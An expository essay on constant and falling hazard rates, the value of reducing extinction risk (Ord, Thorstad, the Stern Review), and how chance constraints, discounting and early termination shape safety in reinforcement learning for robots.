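The careful robot has a value of 1,000 and a hazard of 0.001, so a perfectly safe step gains it 1. The robot that always works fast has a value of 75 and a hazard of 0.02, so a safe step gains it 1.5. A larger hazard makes death at this step more likely but also leaves the robot with less to lose, and the two effects cancel. After the safe step, the robot faces the same hazard as before, with one extra reward.

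By the same reasoning, making N steps safe gains Nv, and cutting one step's hazard by a fraction f gains fv. Halving a hazard of 20 percent for one step is therefore worth as much as halving a hazard of 2 percent. But the gain from cutting the hazard by a fixed amount depends on the starting hazard. Cutting it by one percentage point for one step gains 0.01V, which is v if the hazard is 1 percent and only 0.05v if it is 20 percent. A commenter on Thomas Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* quotes a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that halving the risk is about equally hard at any starting level. If that is right, the fraction cut is a better measure of what a given effort achieves than the number of percentage points.

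Reducing the hazard permanently is worth far more than reducing it for one step. Halving it permanently doubles V, which is a gain of 100v at a hazard of 1 percent, whereas halving it for one step gains v/2.

### A hazard that falls

If the hazard is instead 1 percent for 100 steps and 0.01 percent afterwards, an agent that reaches the safer period can expect 10,000 more rewards. At the start, its chance of getting there is 0.99^100, or 36.6 percent. Removing the first step's hazard raises that chance to 0.99^99, or 37.0 percent. Multiplying the increase of 0.37 percentage points by 10,000v gives about 37v. The rest of the dangerous period adds another 0.6v, so the total gain is about 37.6v, compared with v under a constant hazard.

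When the hazard falls over time, the gain from removing the present danger again depends on its size, but a larger danger doesn't always mean a larger gain. If the first 100 steps each have a hazard of 0.1 percent, removing the hazard from the first step gains about 9v. At 5 percent it gains only about 4v, because the agent will probably die before reaching the safer period. The gain is largest when the hazard is about 1 divided by the number of dangerous steps, or 1 percent here, so the figure of 37.6v is close to the highest this example can give.

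Even this agent is certain to die eventually. Under any constant positive hazard h, the probability of surviving t steps is (1−h)^t, which goes to zero. If the hazard settles at 0.01 percent, this only happens more slowly. The agent has a chance of living forever only if the hazards of all future steps add up to a finite number and none of them equals 1. If the hazard starts at 1 percent and halves at every step, the sum is 2 percent, and the agent has about a 98 percent chance of living forever. If the hazards are 1/101, 1/102, 1/103 and so on, they fall too slowly, and the probability of surviving n steps is 100/(100+n), which goes to zero.

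If an agent has some chance of surviving forever and receives a constant reward, its expected total reward is infinite, so any comparison needs an outer limit. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by Ord, mentions one for humanity: the Earth will remain habitable for roughly another billion years, or 10 million centuries. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 6 this century and zero afterwards until that limit, removing this century's risk is worth about 1.7 million centuries. If the risk is 1 in 6 in every century, removing this century's risk is worth only one century.

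### The Stern Review's extinction rate

The Stern Review discounts future welfare at 0.1 percent a year and justifies this by the risk of extinction. If that rate is a constant yearly chance of extinction, humanity will survive another 1,000 years on average, and removing the risk for one year adds one year to that average. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay that rejects a constant rate, sets out what this one implies over longer periods. The chance of extinction is nearly 1 in 10 within a century, which the essay calls plausible if depressing, and 99.3 percent within 5,000 years. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000.

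Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* describes how the Review became controversial among economists because its discount rate was low. Whether 0.1 percent a year is low depends on the horizon. It reduces the value of a benefit by about a tenth over a century and by nearly all of it over ten thousand years.

According to *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019), an analyst may include the risk of extinction in a discount rate only if the hazard is exogenous and the value of what follows the event doesn't depend on which policy people chose. A plague with causes unrelated to the climate would fail the second condition if climate policy affected how many people it could infect. Extinction usually meets both conditions when the choice is between ordinary climate policies, but not in models where pollution raises the hazard.

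A policy meant to prevent extinction fails the first condition because its purpose is to change the hazard. The analyst must model its benefit as a lower hazard in the years it affects. The analyst must also judge whether the hazard stays constant in later years, because that hazard determines how long the future is expected to last if the policy succeeds.

### Ord's case against a constant rate

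In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) presented a simple constant-hazard model in which the value of reducing the risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and used it to find which assumptions would make the value truly vast. Ord, who considers preventing such catastrophes a priority, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the premise that the hazard stays constant.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity gained the power to destroy itself only in the last century, and that this power is growing faster than its wisdom. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 6 and considers that level unsustainable, because within a few centuries humanity will either stop posing such risks to itself or probably lose its future.

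The arithmetic supports that alternative. At 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 16 percent, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 1 in 9,000. But this doesn't show that the hazard will fall, because a constant hazard is also unsustainable if it eventually kills everyone. To get a high value for prevention, Ord also needs a reasonable probability that humanity will make itself safe soon enough.

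In the same book's appendix on discounting, Ord adds an argument from uncertainty. According to the summary of the book in *The discount rate is not zero*, he discounts the future only for the chance that a catastrophe prevents it, and holds that this rate must vary over time. Humanity may learn to lower the rate, but nobody knows by how much. Ord concludes that we should discount the distant future as if we lived in the safest of the worlds we find plausible.

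This follows a result by the economist Martin Weitzman that an uncertain discount rate is equivalent to a certain one that declines over time, even if the uncertainty doesn't grow (Pannell Discussions, *328. Weitzman discounting*, 2019). The same effect turned a constant but unknown hazard into hyperbolic discounting.

Uncertainty about the extinction rate makes long-term survival more likely than the average rate implies. *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's figure of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. Suppose we give equal credence to 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent. At the average rate of 0.055 percent, humanity would have a 0.4 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. The correct figure is 18 percent, the average of the survival probabilities under the two rates, and almost all of it comes from the lower rate.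 If humanity does survive 5,000 years, the higher rate becomes so improbable that the expected hazard falls to 0.011 percent a year.

Uncertainty about a constant hazard rate does not change the value of removing all of this year's hazard, which is one year whether the rate is 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent. It does raise the value of removing a threat of known size. A threat that adds 0.005 percentage points to this year's hazard reduces expected value by 0.05 years at the higher rate and 0.5 years at the lower one. The average is 0.275 years, about three times the figure calculated from the average rate. Removing all of this year's hazard can gain more than one year on average only if the hazard falls over time in some of the possible worlds.

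### Thorstad's doubts about a falling hazard

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) uses Ord's model to argue that a high risk of extinction usually undermines the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value. Many people who accept that claim also believe that the risk is high, and they think the high risk supports the claim.

With a constant risk of 20 percent per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad then changes the model in the optimist's favour. If an action lowers the risk by a tenth in every century to come, it is still worth only five ninths of a century. If the value of each century grows linearly with time, cutting only this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century, and if the value grows with the square of time, it is worth 4.5 centuries. At a constant risk of 0.2 percent, the same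 cut is worth 50 centuries with linear growth and 49,950 with quadratic growth. Growth adds value mainly to distant centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach at a high constant risk.

If the present risk is high, prevention can be very valuable only if the risk later falls steeply. Thorstad calls the idea that it will the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table gives the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if that risk is 20 percent.

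| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The danger therefore has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares the long version with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of the coming year. It makes more sense for that person to enjoy the time left than to spend heavily on surviving today. (If the danger is short, a higher present risk does make prevention more valuable. With two dangerous centuries, this holds until the risk in each reaches about 50 percent.)

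Thorstad and Ord disagree about whether such a fall is likely. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more unified. But a few nations each already contain more than 5 percent of the world's population. Thorstad reckons that uniting the world would make such a nation care about at most twenty times as many people, and so give it at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. That is orders of magnitude less than the hypothesis requires. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, out of a total risk of 1 in 6.

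Thorstad takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier version of the Trammell and Aschenbrenner model in which a richer society gives up consumption for safety. One objection is that the earlier model makes consumption the source of danger, while people who think the risk is high mostly blame technology. The later version lets the hazard depend on technology, which partly answers the objection. Another objection is that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a technology for deflecting asteroids could also steer them towards the Earth. Thorstad also doubts that real governments would spend as much as an ideal planner would, since each country bears only part of the risk.

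These are objections to arguments that the hazard will fall, and they don't show that it will stay constant. Thorstad also leaves out, for lack of space, the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by bringing all the other risks under control.

*The discount rate is not zero* argues more directly for a constant hazard, on the grounds that known threats linger, technology keeps producing new ones, and dangerous tools become cheaper and easier to obtain. The essay puts the long-run average risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, allows that the present risk may be up to ten times higher, and calculates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. It treats the long-run rate as constant because that rate averages over fluctuations nobody can foresee. But nobody knows the average either, so, as with the two extinction rates above, the chance of surviving into the distant future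 depends mostly on the lower possible rates.

### The replies

*Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts that state risks, such as nuclear war, are the same each century, but rejects this premise for dangers that come from a single transition. Suppose a new technology has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone when it arrives and is harmless afterwards. A constant rate of 0.1 percent a year gives almost the same risk over the first century. After 10,000 years, the chance of survival is still 90 percent with the technology, but less than 1 in 22,000 under the constant rate.

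Some suspected dangers may not exist. Superintelligent AI, for example, may be impossible, in which case it poses no danger in any century. Whether it is possible doesn't change from year to year. The essay quotes Talbot Page as saying that a hypothesis of this kind gets only one "trial". A 10 percent credence that such a danger exists and is fatal therefore lowers the future's expected value by at most a tenth.

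Even so, the essay accepts that one transition is not enough, and agrees with Thorstad that eliminating some risks achieves little if others persist and that the protection has to be permanent. It gives a probability of 5 or 10 percent, which it describes as a subjective judgment, to some development that would secure long-term survival, such as a benign AI with a lasting advantage over its competitors.

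A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* is more confident and puts the chance of reaching a stable, safe state above 50 percent, arguing that aligned AI systems (ones that do what people intend) could vastly outnumber any rogue system and enforce treaties between states. Another commenter doubts that aligned systems could hold off misaligned ones so reliably, and thinks this danger alone might leave a risk of 1 to 5 percent per century. At 1 percent, the top row of the table applies, and prevention is worth at most 1.6 centuries.

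The same dispute arises over models in which the hazard does fall. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a commenter criticizes a model in which the hazard drops to 1 in 10,000 per period and stays there. If a period is a year, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10^−43. The commenter objects that this practically assumes that no advanced civilization can last. Someone who replied to Thorstad in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* agrees that a constant risk after the dangerous period greatly weakens the case for prioritizing the far future.

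A small chance that the risk will fall can outweigh a large chance that it will stay constant. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the risk drops from 20 percent to 0.01 percent per century after two centuries, and a 95 percent chance that it never drops. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.05 × 160 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 8 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk is certain to stay constant. But if the drop would come only after twenty centuries, the same 5 percent chance makes the reduction worth only about a quarter of a century. Thorstad's opponents therefore need a chance that humanity will be safe soon, not just eventually.

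## Limits on the probability of failure

The value of preventing a catastrophe depends on things nobody has measured, such as how the hazard will change over the coming centuries. A designer who can't say how bad a failure would be can still limit how likely it is. A chance constraint requires the probability of a specified failure to stay below a set limit, such as 1 percent, and the agent maximizes reward within that limit. The usual alternatives are to subtract a penalty for the failure or to end the run.

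### A penalty, an ending or a limit

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step and discounts at γ = 0.99. Overloading one of its joints would give it an extra reward of 1 now, but the joint would then certainly break at step 500.

If the only consequence is a penalty K at the moment of the break, the discounted loss is 0.99^500 × K, or 0.0066K. The robot overloads the joint unless the penalty is more than about 152 times the immediate gain.

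If the break ends the run instead, the robot loses its rewards from step 500 onward. Those rewards will be worth 100 at step 500 but are worth only 0.66 now, so the robot still overloads the joint. Termination acts like a penalty equal to the continuation value, so it deters a robot more when the robot has more future reward to lose.

A chance constraint that limits the probability of a break within 1,000 steps to 1 percent rules out the overload, however large the gain. But it covers only the period the designer chose. If that period were only the first 400 steps, the robot could overload the joint without violating the constraint.

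A limit can also lead to behaviour that no penalty would produce. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doing nothing has no cost but always fails, while trying has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the controller has to succeed with probability at least 0.25, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to flip a coin and try only on heads. If the limit is replaced with a penalty K for failing, doing nothing has a cost of K and trying has an average cost of 1 + K/2. The controller then never tries if K is below 2 and always tries if K is above 2. At exactly 2, both options and the coin flip have the same expected cost, so the penalty gives the controller no reason to choose the coin flip.

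### The discounted probability of failure

Let τ be the failure time, counting the present step as 0, and let γ^τ be zero if the failure never happens. With a penalty K for failure, the expected discounted penalty is K × E[γ^τ].

If the robot also had a constant chance 1−γ of dying at each step, independent of everything it does, it would survive to step τ with probability γ^τ. The factor E[γ^τ] is therefore the probability that the failure comes before this imaginary death. For the overloaded joint, that probability is 0.0066.

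If a robot has a constant failure hazard f of 0.001 per step, then

E[γ^τ] = f + γ(1−f)f + γ²(1−f)²f + … = f/(1 − γ(1−f)) = 0.001/0.01099 = 0.091.

The imaginary death is ten times as likely as the failure at each step, so the failure comes first about once in eleven lives. Other probabilities describe the same robot equally well:

| Probability | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | Will the robot fail at the next step, if it has not failed yet? |
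| 0.091 | Will it fail before an independent death with a hazard of 0.01 per step? |
| 0.632 | Will it fail within 1,000 steps? |
| 1 | Will it ever fail? |

The figure of 0.091 is useful if the robot really has an independent hazard of 0.01, for instance because its owner scraps 1 percent of robots at every step for reasons unrelated to failure. If the designer chose γ to make training stable, nothing in the robot's world corresponds to the imaginary death. A limit of 1 percent on E[γ^τ] would then allow a failure hazard of 0.000101, at which 9.6 percent of robots fail within 1,000 steps. It would also allow the overloaded joint, which is certain to break.

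Discounting a success gives a cautious estimate. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a discounted value for arriving safely in a chosen set of states, and interprets it both as a discounted arrival time and as arrival before a random horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is sure to arrive at step 500 scores only 0.0066. A designer who trusts that score underestimates a good robot, which is a safer mistake than trusting a discounted failure probability and underestimating a danger.

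### Safety values that discount

A safety value function predicts how close a robot will come to failure. It starts from a safety signal ℓ, which might be negative while the robot is balanced and positive once it has fallen. For a fixed policy without randomness, the safety value of a state is the worst signal from then on, so

V(s) = max{ℓ(s), V(s′)},

where s′ is the next state. A negative value means that the robot will never fall.

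This equation has the same defect as the one for the robot that could stay at its dock forever. If a robot stands still, the equation reads V = max{ℓ, V}, and any number from ℓ upward satisfies it. In 2019, Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor to remove the ambiguity. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, give the result as

V(s) = (1−γ)ℓ(s) + γ max{ℓ(s), V(s′)},

and interpret γ as the probability that the run continues. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same interpretation for robots that have to reach a goal as well as avoid danger.

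The discount changes which states count as safe. Suppose the signal is −1 until a certain crash at step m and +1 from then on. The discounted value at the start is 2γ^m − 1, which is positive only if γ^m is above one half. At γ = 0.99, a state from which a crash is certain in 69 or more steps therefore has a negative value and counts as safe. A robot that acts 50 times a second would get less than 1.4 seconds of warning. To flag a crash 500 steps away, γ would have to be above 0.9986.

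The discounted value becomes exact only as γ approaches 1, so training programs usually raise γ during training. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the discounted version a good approximation but not an exact solution. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026), El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues object that earlier versions gained a unique solution by changing what the value means, and they propose an equation that preserves the original safe set.

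Chen and colleagues keep the original aim but change how the program learns. It looks ahead a random number of steps, 100 on average in their main setting, and takes the worst signal it finds. It adds its own estimate of the later danger only with a probability that shrinks as the look-ahead grows. This probability is what guarantees a unique solution, so the designer can lengthen the look-ahead without losing the guarantee. In tests on simulated and real humanoid robots, the method separated safe from unsafe states more accurately than the discounted equation did. (The tests had to judge lasting safety from short runs, on the assumption that a robot still safe at the end would stay safe.)

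The discount is unnecessary if the designer considers only a limited number of steps, as *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) does. The calculation then starts at the last step and works backwards.

### Limits over a fixed or endless run

A fixed number of steps also gives a chance constraint a definite meaning. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require that

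P(the robot is in a safe state at every step from 0 to H) ≥ 1 − ε,

where H is the last step covered and ε is the permitted probability of failure. They point out that this is not equivalent to the more common constraint on an expected total cost. Suppose 1 percent of runs leave the robot on the ground for 100 steps and the rest go perfectly. The average number of unsafe steps is 1, exactly as if every run had one brief stumble. But the probability of an unsafe step is 1 percent in one case and 100 percent in the other.

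Mestres and colleagues' algorithm estimates the failure probability from a batch of runs before each update. Among the policy changes that satisfy the estimated limit, it then picks the one closest to the best change for reward. Under their bound, keeping the sampling error below 0.01 with 99 percent confidence takes about 120,000 runs per update, and more updates mean more chances for an estimate to be wrong. They nevertheless trained controllers that worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and a small drone without further training. They acknowledge that the version they used on the robots doesn't meet all the assumptions of their proofs.

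Some authors use "probability" for the share of steps at which something goes wrong. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, train legged robots under such "probabilistic constraints", for example on joint torque. To keep the share below D, they limit the discounted number of bad steps to D/(1−γ). With D = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1, so a robot could have one bad step at the start of every run and still comply. If bad steps came independently, 1 percent of the time, a robot would almost certainly have at least one in 1,000 steps. Such a limit makes sense for a motor that tolerates brief overloads, but it would be a poor way to keep a robot from walking off a cliff.

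Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, limit the probability that a machine ever leaves its safe set. They write this probability as a sum, over all future steps, of the chance that the first violation happens at that step. Under a constant failure hazard the sum is 1, so no policy can meet a limit below 1. Such a limit can be met only if some policy makes the chance of a first violation fall fast enough, for instance because random disturbances die away as the machine approaches its resting point.

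Cordiano and colleagues discount the running costs but not the failures. Later savings are therefore worth less, while a failure counts the same whenever it happens, so the best action in a given state may change over time. It may also depend on the past, since a machine that has already left the safe set can't break the constraint a second time. To account for both, Cordiano and colleagues add the current weight γ^t and a record of past violations to the state. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also lets the policy use information about the past, and its constraints limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget.

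### Failing on purpose

A chance constraint permits some failures, and a controller may use them to save resources. Schmid and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target with probability 0.6 within 15 steps while using as little energy as possible. Under the standard method, the robot sometimes stayed near its starting point, which used almost no energy, and otherwise took a long, safe route.

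Their remedy is to minimize the cost of only the successful runs, on the grounds that the battery a crashed drone used doesn't matter. In a layout with a narrow slit through an obstacle, the average cost of a successful run fell from 16.2 to 14.3 because the robot now risked the slit. The average cost of a failed run rose from 0.7 to 6.8 because failed runs were now genuine attempts. The average over all runs therefore rose from 9.5 to 11.4.

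A limit on the probability of failure suits failures that nobody can undo. If the failure is only that an office reaches 26 °C on a summer afternoon, the owner may want to accept it to save energy.

Ending the run at a failure wouldn't cure the problem, because a robot with only costs to pay gains by dying early.

### Ending the run at the first violation

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turns a constrained task into an ordinary one, called an early-terminated decision process, by ending the run with a final reward r_e when its total cost exceeds a budget. For tasks of fixed length without randomness, the paper proves that the two tasks have the same best policy if r_e is low enough.

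For example, suppose a task has 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and r_e is −100. If a run breaks the constraint, its rewards before the final −100 add up to at most 99, so its total is negative and therefore worse than that of any permitted run, which is at least zero.

The argument doesn't apply to a task where every policy has some risk of failure. A very low r_e then makes the agent reduce that risk as far as it can, even if the designer would have accepted 1 percent. With a moderate r_e, the agent trades the risk of failure against other reward, and the resulting probability of failure may be above or below the designer's limit.

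An agent with a budget of several violations must also remember how much of the budget it has used. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies runs that may end at any step with a probability that depends on accumulated cost, and shows that this total is all the agent needs to remember from its past. Sun and colleagues usually avoid the extra memory by allowing no violations. They report that this works well on most standard tests, though it can fail on tasks that are impossible without some violations.

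Early termination can speed up learning because the agent doesn't have to explore forbidden states. If half of 1,000 states are forbidden, early termination roughly halves the worst-case loss of reward during learning. But an untrained agent constantly breaks constraints. In a small maze lined with lava, most of its runs ended so soon that it rarely saw anything beyond the area around its starting point.

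### Constraints as Terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, soften the rule for walking robots. In their method, Constraints as Terminations, a violation at step k sets a termination probability δ_k, and the robot maximizes

E[Σ_t (Π_{k=0}^{t} γ(1−δ_k)) R_t].

This is the state-dependent discount again, with the designer's δ in place of a real hazard. The product includes the present step, so a violation scales down the reward for that step and all later rewards. The simulation continues after a violation, so the robot can learn to recover.

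For each constraint i, let x_i be the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. Then

δ = max over i of p_i × min(x_i/x_i^max, 1),

where x_i^max is a running average of the largest recent violations and p_i is the highest termination probability for that constraint. Suppose p_i is 0.25, the largest recent torque violation is 8 units and the robot exceeds the limit by 2. Then δ is 0.25 × 2/8, or 0.0625, and the robot keeps 94 percent of its later rewards. After ten such violations it keeps 52 percent. If training brings the largest violation down to 2 units, the same excess gives a δ of 0.25, so the method becomes stricter as the robot improves.

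Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_i to 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. As in SoloParkour, rewards must not be negative, so that the robot never gains by violating a constraint. Chane-Sane and colleagues add that this requirement loses no generality if rewards have some other lower bound, presumably because one can add a constant to them. However, the size of the constant affects how strictly the robot obeys the constraints.

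In a simulation on flat ground, with more than 60 constraint terms, the results were as follows.

| Method | Average return | Share of time with excessive torque |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 | 0.5 percent |
| Penalties for constraint violations (N-P3O) | 593.2 | 8 percent |
| Termination at any violation | 0 | not reported |

Ending the episode at any constraint violation failed completely. Early in training, a robot with dozens of constraints violates at least one almost all the time, and since every violation is treated as equally bad, the training signal doesn't reflect improvement.

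The 0.5 percent is a share of time, like the limit that Kim and colleagues use. At 50 actions a second, it amounts to about 15 steps a minute that violate a torque limit. The robot obeys its limits well on average, but the probability of getting through a minute without a violation may be very low.

In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) use the method to limit the force with which a humanoid and a four-legged robot hit the ground. They apply it only while the robot learns basic movements. A second program then learns to combine these movements into tasks, and they found that the robot still stayed within the limits.

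### Survival at a random step

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* identifies the constrained problem that a method of this kind solves. It mostly uses the continuation probability

1 − δ = e^(−wx),

where x is the total size of the violations at a step and w sets how much they matter.

Let N be the step of the last reward before the imaginary death. The agent receives the reward of step N if the modelled run has survived through that step, and nothing otherwise. The constraint is

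P(the modelled run survives through step N) ≥ ρ.

If the modelled run ends at step τ, it fails this test whenever N is at or after τ, which has probability E[γ^τ]. The constraint therefore limits the discounted failure probability to 1−ρ, and it is just as lenient about late failures. The paper notes that a run certain to end at step m still has a survival probability of 1 − γ^m. For m = 500 and γ = 0.99, that is 99.3 percent.

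This formulation also explains why survival bonuses work so well. Add a constant c to every reward. The agent collects c at step N if the modelled run has survived, so its expected reward rises by exactly

c × P(survival through step N).

A reward offset therefore sets the weight on the survival constraint. If a designer measures effort f on a scale from 0 to 1 and sets the reward to 1 − f, the constant 1 already adds the full survival probability to the objective, so the robot may need no further bonus for surviving.

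The survival probability is a poor measure of the size of the violations, however. In a counterexample from the paper, the agent commits a single violation of size M with probability q and otherwise commits none. Choosing q = (1−s)/(1−e^(−wM)) keeps the survival probability at s as M grows. With s = 0.9 and w = 1, the expected violation is 0.16 for M = 1, about 1 for M = 10 and 100 for M = 1,000. A violation of size 10 already ends the modelled run almost certainly, so making it a hundred times larger hardly changes the survival probability. A designer who wants to distinguish an accident from a catastrophe needs a separate penalty or constraint for the catastrophe.

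Such a method also can't keep track of a budget unless the state includes how much of it the agent has used. Suppose the budget allows one violation, and two histories lead to the same state, one with a violation and one without. A risky action should be allowed after the history without a violation and forbidden after the other, but a δ that depends only on the current state and action is the same in both cases.

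### Modelled endings and working robots

The probability of an ending in the model depends on w, which the designer chooses, because an ending is not a physical failure. The paper's experiments use w = 0.2 for simulated human walking and w = 0.9 for standard safety tests. A violation of size 1 leaves a continuation probability of 82 percent at the lower setting and 41 percent at the higher one, even though the robot makes the same movement and is no more likely to break. A survival probability from such a model therefore can't be used to estimate reliability. The method also only discourages dangerous actions, so the paper recommends additional safeguards where some actions must be impossible.

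The walking experiments used three simulated bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus effort, with no added bonus. A violation occurred when the body missed the target speed, hit the ground with a force of more than 1.3 times body weight, strained its joints or used too many muscles. The baseline was a specialized method that keeps adjusting the weight on effort during training.

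The best gaits from the two methods resembled human walking about equally well, with scores within two percentage points on every body. On the 90-muscle body, the new method reached its best score after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the specialized one. These are averages over three training runs, and the paper calls the score a coarse indicator. Here the violations were signs of a bad gait, so it mattered little that they weren't linked to physical failure.

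The Safety Gymnasium benchmark is a harder test because it limits the average total cost per run to 25. After a million steps, one version of the method, VT-MPO, met the limit on six of eight tasks. In a task where a two-legged runner has to respect a speed limit, an unconstrained learner had a return of 8,654 and a cost of 979, while VT-MPO had a return of 2,021 and a cost of 1.6.

But on a task where a car has to press buttons while avoiding hazards, VT-MPO had a cost of 303, higher than the unconstrained learner's 250. None of the other methods compared met the limit there either. Changing w didn't help much. In tests with another version of the method, a small w gave a return of 11.3 with a cost of 232, and a larger w gave no cost and no return.

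The paper had predicted trouble on this task because the survival probability determines the expected cost only if accumulated violations follow a particular exponential distribution, and an unconstrained car's do not.

### When termination can replace a constraint

Termination works best as a substitute when the designer wants no failures and some policy can achieve that. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) covers this case for finite processes. If every reward is positive and the agent can avoid the states that end the run, the best policy for the undiscounted total avoids them. With suitable settings, the best discounted policy also avoids them.

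The settings matter. Suppose safe work earns 1 per step and never fails, while risky work earns 1 + g with a failure hazard of 0.001 that ends the run. The robot chooses safe work if

g < 0.001γ/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.099, so a 10 percent bonus is enough to make the robot choose work that will eventually destroy it. At γ = 0.9999, the bonus would have to be about ten times the reward for safe work. A designer who uses termination to prevent failures therefore needs a γ close to 1, or a large survival bonus, even if a lower γ would make training easier.

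Termination is a poor substitute for a constraint that allows a set number of violations or a set probability of failure within a given time. It may still produce a policy that meets the limit, but the designer has to check by counting failures over the relevant period. By the rule of three, 300 test runs of 1,000 steps without a failure would support a limit of 1 percent per run. A limit of one in a million would require 3 million such runs without a failure.
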